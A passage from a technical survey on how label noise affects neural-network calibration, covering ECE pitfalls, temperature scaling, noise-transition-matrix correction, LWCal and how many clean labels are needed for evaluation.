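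Early-learning regularisation (ELR) may have the opposite effect, because it rewards a network for agreeing confidently with its earlier predictions. Suppose there are ten classes and symmetric noise has made 40% of the labels wrong. The network is shown a clear picture of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, as it did earlier in training. Averaged over many such pictures, cross-entropy pushes the "cat" score down with strength 0.3, while the ELR term pushes it up with strength 1.27 at λ = 3, Liu and colleagues' setting for this kind of noise. At a probability of 0.99, the two strengths are 0.39 and 1.48, so confidence keeps rising towards 100%. For a network with ELR's 89.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, that would mean overconfidence of up to 11 points, much less than the underconfidence expected from early stopping at a similar noise rate. This is only a calculation, but it makes ELR a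 good candidate for a calibration test.

DivideMix, a widely used sample selection method, uses each example's loss to estimate whether the label is correct, then discards the suspect labels and trains on those images without them. *Is one annotation enough?* (2022) reports its ECE on images that are often ambiguous. The ECE was 10.5% with an average of 0.1 annotations per image, 4.7% with 0.2 and 4.4% with five. More annotations give the network more labels to learn from as well as more reliable ones, so these figures do not isolate the effect of wrong labels.

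No measurement shows that any of these methods improves both accuracy and calibration to clean labels when the training labels are noisy. The table lists the three kinds of evidence separately.

| Method | Accuracy, noisy training labels | Calibration, clean training labels | Calibration, noisy training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Better | Often better | Underconfident before memorisation |
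| Pre-training | Better | Better | One language model, underconfident; no comparison with training from scratch found |
| Mixup | Better | Better | No measurement found |
| Label smoothing | Better | Better | No measurement found |
| SAM | Better | Better | No measurement found |
| ELR | Better | No measurement found | No measurement found |
| DivideMix | Better | No measurement found | ECE on ambiguous images; effect of noise not isolated |

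### Noisy test labels

Some papers measure accuracy and calibration against different labels. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) has a results table that reports accuracy on clean test labels and ECE on test labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels. A network could have a perfect ECE on the corrupted labels and still be badly underconfident on clean ones.

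Calibration measurements can be corrected for label noise when the noise rate is known. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the clean accuracy of each confidence bin from its noisy accuracy. This requires knowing the average noise rate in the bin, but not which labels are wrong. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a bin with 54% confidence and 54% noisy accuracy looks perfectly calibrated, but its estimated clean accuracy is 89%.

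Hanada and Futami found the same problem with human label noise on CIFAR-10N. Their classifier was CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, and they used the human labels only to adjust and test its probabilities. The experiment therefore does not show how training on human errors affects a network's calibration.

### Bins and averages

ECE can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin. If half the predictions in a bin with 55% confidence were always right and the other half were right only 10% of the time, the measured gap would be zero. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) includes a short program that exploits this to produce an ECE of just 0.003 for extremely miscalibrated predictions.

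Label noise makes such cancellation more likely because it narrows the range of confidence. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a network whose predicted probabilities match the noisy label distribution never gives a class more than 60%. Clear images then fall into one or two bins, along with less clear images that may differ in noise rate or difficulty.

ECE also leaves out every probability except the highest, though a doctor choosing between two plausible diagnoses would want both probabilities to be right. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier at 40 noise levels, with up to 5% of the labels redrawn at random. As noise increased, accuracy and certainty both fell, and more of the probabilities above 0.1 belonged to classes that ECE leaves out.

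Reporting average confidence alongside ECE helps, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. When ECE and this gap are nearly equal, almost all bins err in the same direction. In the ModernBERT run with 40% noise, for example, ECE was 24.4% and the gap was 24.3 points, so the model was underconfident in almost every bin. At 10% noise, ECE was 6.4% and the gap was 4.6 points, so some bins were overconfident.

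### Reporting only the best epoch

The epoch at which calibration is measured can greatly change the result. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, underconfidence was greatest just as the network began to fit the wrong labels, which is about when early stopping would ideally end training. Measuring calibration only then would suggest that label noise makes networks severely underconfident, while measuring it only at the end would show a small average gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the network had by then memorised many wrong labels.

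Researchers should not combine the highest accuracy from any epoch with the lowest ECE from any other, because the network may not achieve both at the same epoch. For a fair comparison, they would choose one epoch using the noisy validation labels, then report accuracy, average confidence and ECE on a test set with clean labels for both that epoch and the last one.

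## Can probabilities be corrected when the labels are noisy?

Evenly spread label noise lowers a network's confidence by an amount that can be calculated from the noise rate, so anyone who knows the rate can largely reverse the effect. Estimating the rate is harder, because it cannot be determined from noisy labels without further assumptions.

### Temperature scaling aims at the noisy labels

Temperature scaling, the usual correction after training, divides the network's raw class scores z by a single positive number T:

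pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Values of T above 1 lower confidence and values below 1 raise it, but the predicted class stays the same. The standard way to choose T is to minimise cross-entropy on held-out validation labels. Since cross-entropy is strictly proper, noisy validation labels pull the probabilities towards g̃ instead of g.

Suppose that a network trained on clean labels correctly gives a picture a 90% chance of showing a cat and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. If 40% of the validation labels are wrong, the temperature that best fits them for such pictures is 1.85, which lowers the probability of "cat" to 54%. Temperature scaling has then made a calibrated network underconfident. A network trained on equally noisy labels may already give 54%, in which case the best temperature is 1 and the network stays underconfident.

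Clean validation labels would help, but a single temperature cannot fully undo the noise because different predictions need different temperatures. Raising a probability of 0.544 back to the correct 0.9 takes T = 0.54, while raising 0.322 back to 0.5 takes T = 0.66. For a picture that certainly shows a cat, the correct probability is 1, and T would have to approach zero to restore it.

Noisy test labels can hide poor calibration. In *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, temperature scaling lowered the main method's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 from 4.2% to 2.2%, but only as measured against noisy test labels.

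When annotators disagree because the images are ambiguous, it is better to fit T to all their answers than to the majority vote. Tao and colleagues prove that this selects the temperature whose probabilities come closest to the annotators' distribution. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that fitting to single labels did worse in all nine configurations tested, by 0.002 to 0.134 on the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Fitting to all the answers doesn't remove careless mistakes, which also count towards the annotators' distribution.

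### Inverting the noise

Solving the lemma that links clean and noisy probabilities for g gives

g = (g̃ − ω/(K − 1)) / (1 − ωK/(K − 1)).

With ten classes and ω = 0.4, a noisy probability of 0.544 becomes (0.544 − 0.044)/0.556 = 0.9, the correct clean probability. The table shows how the result for the same picture changes with the assumed noise rate.

| Assumed ω | "Cat" | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
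| 0.20 | 0.671 | 0.037 |
| 0.30 | 0.767 | 0.026 |
| 0.40 (correct) | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| 0.45 | 0.989 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 1.100 | −0.011 |

If we assume 30% noise, the corrected probability is 13 points too low, though still much closer to the true value than the uncorrected 54%. If we assume 50%, the correction gives a "probability" above 1 and negative values for the other classes.

Even with the correct rate, the formula magnifies any error in the network's estimate of g̃, because it divides by a number below 1. With ten classes, an error of 2 percentage points becomes 3.6 points at 40% noise and 18 points at 80%. At 80% noise, a picture that certainly shows a cat has a noisy probability of 0.20, and a network that estimates 0.22 gets a corrected value of 1.18. Clipping the results to between 0 and 1 makes them valid but biases them. For pictures that certainly show a cat, clipping removes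 overestimates and keeps underestimates, so the average is too low.

The formula also assumes that the network has learned g̃ and has not started to memorise the training labels. If memorisation has pushed "cat" up to 0.95, the corrected value at 40% noise is 1.63. Temperature scaling on noisy validation labels could help by bringing the probabilities closer to g̃ before the inversion.

For class-dependent noise, the transition matrix Q, with one row for each true class, takes the place of the single rate:

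g̃ = Qᵀg, and therefore g = (Qᵀ)⁻¹g̃,

provided that Q has an inverse.

### Correction during training

Forward Correction instead applies the matrix during training, to the network's output f(x). With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest when Qᵀf(x) = g̃. If Q is correct and has an inverse, f(x) then equals g, the clean probabilities. Since f(x) comes from the usual final layer, its values always lie between 0 and 1.

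If nobody knows Q, the network can learn it in a noise-adaptation layer, an extra layer placed after the predicted probabilities. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) introduced the version used in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Coby Penso. It minimises

cross-entropy(ỹ, Qᵀf(x)) + λ log det Q,

and keeps each diagonal entry of Q larger than the others in its row. After training, the user removes the layer and keeps f(x).

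The determinant term is needed because the cross-entropy alone does not distinguish noise from ambiguity. The true matrix with f = g and a matrix that leaves every label unchanged with f = g̃ both fit the noisy labels perfectly. Noisier matrices have smaller determinants, so the extra term favours the noisiest matrix that still fits the data.

Penso's results suggest that this approach can preserve confidence. One of his data sets, PathMNIST, has images of colon tissue in nine classes. A pre-trained network fine-tuned with the layer on labels with 20% noise had an accuracy of 84.5%. Its adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, was 3.4% on clean test labels before any further correction, compared with 4.5% after training on clean labels. A network calibrated to the noisy labels would have been underconfident by about 15 points. However, Penso did not include a comparison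 network without the layer, so some of the confidence may have come from memorisation, which loss correction does not prevent.

### Where does the matrix come from?

Clean labels for some of the images make it possible to estimate the matrix by counting. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) gives a formula in which each entry is the share of examples from one true class that received a given noisy label.

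When no clean labels are available, most methods estimate the matrix from anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. For a picture that certainly shows a cat, the probabilities of each noisy label are the "cat" row of the matrix. The standard method trains a network on the noisy labels, finds the image with the highest predicted probability for each class, and uses that image's predicted probabilities as that class's row.

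*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) points out that the estimates are wrong if the data contain no anchor points. Suppose the picture most likely to show a cat has only a 90% chance of showing one. At 40% noise, the probability that it is labelled "cat" is 0.544, so the method infers a noise rate of 45.6%. The inversion then raises the picture's probability of showing a cat to 1, which makes the network overconfident. Memorisation causes the opposite error. If the network gives its most confident cat a probability of 0.99, the method infers a noise rate of only 1% and the correction changes almost nothing.

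*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of inputs for each class instead of a single image. For each class, the method learns a rule that accepts a small group of inputs, chosen so that as many as possible carry that class's label. It then estimates that class's part of the matrix from the label frequencies in the group, counted on separate data. In experiments on MNIST and a data set of letters, the method's error kept falling as the number of examples grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off.

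De Juan and colleagues' error bound multiplies the impurity of the accepted group by a constant that grows with the noise. For ten classes with symmetric noise, the constant is 3.6 at 40% noise and 18 at 80%. They warn that the method may perform poorly when some classes are rare.

All these methods assume that errors depend only on the class. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that many combinations of matrix and clean probabilities can fit the same noisy data, and that anchor points make the answer unique. If the matrix can differ for every image, noisy labels cannot identify it without further assumptions. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) prove in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that three independent noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient in that case, but most data sets have only one.

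A single noise rate is easier to estimate than a whole matrix, but the estimate can still be far off. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare the pattern of weights each training example pushes on with the average for each class. They flag an example if a different label would fit better, and estimate the noise rate as the share of examples flagged.

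| Labels | True noise rate | Estimate after 2 epochs | Estimate after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, worst version | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric noise | 19.7% | 27.6% | 19.2% |
| Food-101, symmetric noise | 39.8% | 53.5% | 38.1% |

These results are for a small vision transformer. After 40 epochs on the human labels of CIFAR-10N, the estimate is 10 points too low, about the same mistake as assuming 30% noise in the earlier example. After two epochs, the estimate is very good on CIFAR-10N but much too high on the other two data sets, where the network had not yet learned many of the correct labels. Counting how often the network's prediction differs from the training label works about as well on CIFAR-10N after two epochs (39.5%), but gives 0.6% after 40 because the network has by then memorised the errors.

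### Temperature scaling with corrected accuracy

Penso also corrects probabilities after training, using his estimate of the clean accuracy in each confidence bin. His noisy temperature scaling works as follows:

1. Sort the validation images by confidence and divide them into equal bins.
2. Measure the accuracy in each bin against the noisy labels, convert it to an estimated clean accuracy, and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1.
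3. Choose the temperature that minimises the average gap between confidence and estimated accuracy.

For class-dependent noise, step 2 uses a table of predicted classes against noisy labels for each bin. Multiplying the table by the inverse of the transition matrix and summing the diagonal of the result gives the estimated clean accuracy.

Penso first tested the method on networks trained with clean labels, using validation labels with a known noise rate of 20%. Besides PathMNIST, he used chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) and photographs of skin lesions (HAM10000). The table shows the adaptive ECE of a 50-layer residual network on clean test labels.

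| Data | No scaling | Ordinary scaling, clean labels | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Corrected scaling, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% |
| HAM10000 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| PathMNIST | 11.5% | 2.2% | 13.0% | 2.4% |

Ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels was worse than no scaling on all three data sets. It treated low agreement with the noisy labels as overconfidence, and the fitted temperature rose linearly with the noise rate. Corrected scaling came close to scaling with clean labels.

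In a more realistic test, the training and validation labels were both noisy, and the noise-adaptation layer estimated the matrix.

| Data | Noise | No scaling | Ordinary scaling | Corrected, true matrix | Corrected, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 5% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 20% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| ChestX-ray14, balanced | 5% | 25.5% | 5.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
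| ChestX-ray14, balanced | 20% | 21.3% | 10.5% | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| HAM10000 | 20% | 4.8% | 19.1% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| PathMNIST | 20% | 3.4% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The method failed on the full ChestX-ray14 data at 5% noise, where its error was more than twice that of ordinary scaling. More than 60% of those images belong to the class "no finding", and Penso says there is no reliable way to estimate the matrix for such unbalanced data. The method worked with the true matrix. It also did better than ordinary scaling once he removed the dominant class. On HAM10000, correction with the estimated matrix was slightly worse than no correction.

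Small errors in the assumed noise rate matter less. On PathMNIST with 20% label noise, a wide range of assumed rates still gave much better calibration than ordinary scaling.

All the noise in these experiments was artificial and depended only on the class. If people make more mistakes on difficult images, the low-confidence bins have more noise than average. The method would then underestimate the clean accuracy in those bins and overestimate it where confidence is high.

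### Calibrating without a noise rate

LWCal, which Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *LWCAL*, needs neither a noise rate nor clean labels. It gives less weight to validation labels that the classifier finds implausible. For a two-class problem, let ℓᵢ be the cross-entropy loss on example i. The weight is

wᵢ = σ(−(ℓᵢ − m)/(1.4826 s)), limited to between 0.05 and 1,

where σ is the logistic function, m is the median loss, and s is the median distance from m. A label with the median loss therefore gets a weight of 0.5. LWCal then fits an isotonic regression, a curve from the classifier's scores to probabilities that may rise or stay level but never fall.

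A second version, Gated-LWCal, moves back towards the original scores when too many labels contradict the classifier. It starts to do this at 29% disagreement and returns the original scores unchanged at 41% or above.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues tested both versions on nine small tabular data sets, three of them synthetic, with noise in the training and validation labels. Their main classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the results may not carry over to deep networks. The table shows average ECE on clean test labels.

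| Noise | No calibration | Ordinary isotonic regression | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 15.1% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% |
| 40% | 18.5% | 16.6% | 19.8% |

LWCal helped at noise rates up to 30% but hurt at 40%. Its ECE averaged 11.3% over all the noisy runs, compared with 5.7% for isotonic regression fitted to clean labels. Its ECE was lower under symmetric noise (8.0%) than when annotators mostly missed positive cases (14.6%). In the latter case, LWCal raised cross-entropy on clean test labels from 0.428 without calibration to 0.450, while Gated-LWCal lowered it to 0.410.

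The weighting can distort probabilities, because an implausible label can be correct. Suppose that 70% of the examples with a certain score are truly positive, and that positive labels get a weight of 0.6 and negative labels 0.2. Even with clean labels, the weighted share of positives is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.06), or 88%. LWCal therefore tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1. This offsets the underconfidence caused by noise, but the two effects need not be equally large.

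### Several unreliable annotators

Hanada and Futami use repeated labels to estimate how often each annotator errs, and then correct the labels. Their method covers two classes. Let a be the chance that an annotator calls a negative example positive, and b the chance that the annotator calls a positive example positive. The annotator's label A, which is 0 or 1, becomes

U = (A − a)/(b − a).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a positive label becomes 1.29 and a negative one −0.14. Neither is a valid probability, but truly positive examples average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 and truly negative ones average 0, matching the clean labels. Replacing the labels with U in the ECE formula gives an estimate of calibration to the clean labels.

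Whether a and b can be found without clean labels depends on the number of annotators. Three annotators can give eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of positive examples. Hanada and Futami show that this is enough if the annotators err independently and are better than chance. One annotator is generally not enough. Two provide too little information on their own, but they are enough if the classifier's scores divide the examples into two groups with different shares of positives, because the two groups together provide six numbers for six unknowns.

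Hanada and Futami recalibrate a classifier by dividing its scores into bins and replacing each score with the average of U in its bin, clipped between 0 and 1. They tested this on four tabular data sets with two to four simulated annotators. The table shows ECE on clean test labels, averaged over several kinds of classifier.

| Data | Before | Bins fitted to average answers | Bins fitted to corrected labels |
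|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| CreditDefault | 8.4% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| HMDA | 6.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| MEPS | 10.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

Fitting to the average answers usually made calibration worse, while fitting to the corrected labels improved it on every data set. Temperature scaling with corrected labels was less reliable and raised ECE on MEPS to 12.1%. A single temperature may not be flexible enough to fix the classifier's errors, even when it is fitted to the right target.

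The method assumes that, within each true class, annotators' error rates do not vary with the classifier's score, and that annotators do not tend to make the same mistakes. The simulated annotators meet these assumptions, but human annotators may not. On CIFAR-10N, where human errors depend on the image, the correction still lowered ECE against the original labels. ECE against the workers' average answers rose from 2.8% to 4.3%, as expected if those answers are the wrong target.

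### How many clean labels would be enough?

A random sample of images with trustworthy labels makes assumptions about the noise unnecessary. The simplest thing to measure with it is the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. For a network with accuracy A, the number of clean labels needed to measure this gap to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² · A(1 − A)/e².

| Accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
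|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 140 | 380 | 860 |
| 80% | 250 | 680 | 1,540 |

Even fewer labels are enough to detect large errors. With 100 clean labels, the margin of error for the ModernBERT model trained on 40% noise would be about 8 points, well below its underconfidence of 24 points.

Measuring ECE takes more labels, because chance differences in the bins do not cancel out. A perfectly calibrated network with ten equally filled bins, each with an accuracy of about 90%, would show an ECE of nearly 4% by chance with 400 clean labels and about 1.7% with 2,000. Hanada and Futami's error bound is much more conservative, because it has to hold for any data. For ten bins and perfect labels, it requires about 23,600 examples to keep the sampling error below 3 points with 95% confidence.

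Noisy labels are cheaper than clean ones, but each gives less information about a model's accuracy. With ten classes, 40% symmetric noise and 90% clean accuracy, it takes about 3,400 noisy labels to estimate the clean accuracy to within 3 percentage points, nine times as many as with clean labels. The estimate assumes the noise rate is known exactly. If the assumed rate is off by one point, the estimated accuracy is off by about 1.6 points, and adding more noisy labels does not reduce this error.

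For the same reason, a small clean sample is better used to measure accuracy directly than to estimate the noise rate. Comparing 380 clean labels with the noisy labels for the same images would give the noise rate to within about 5 points, and the corrected accuracy only to within about 8. Measuring accuracy directly with the same 380 clean labels gives it to within 3 points, even if the noise depends on the image. These labels can also be used to fit a temperature, since that is only one number.

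The sample has to be random, because relabelling only the images that look suspicious would measure the network's performance on those images alone. A small random sample also gives little information about rare classes. If a disease appears in 2% of scans, 380 clean labels will include only about eight cases.
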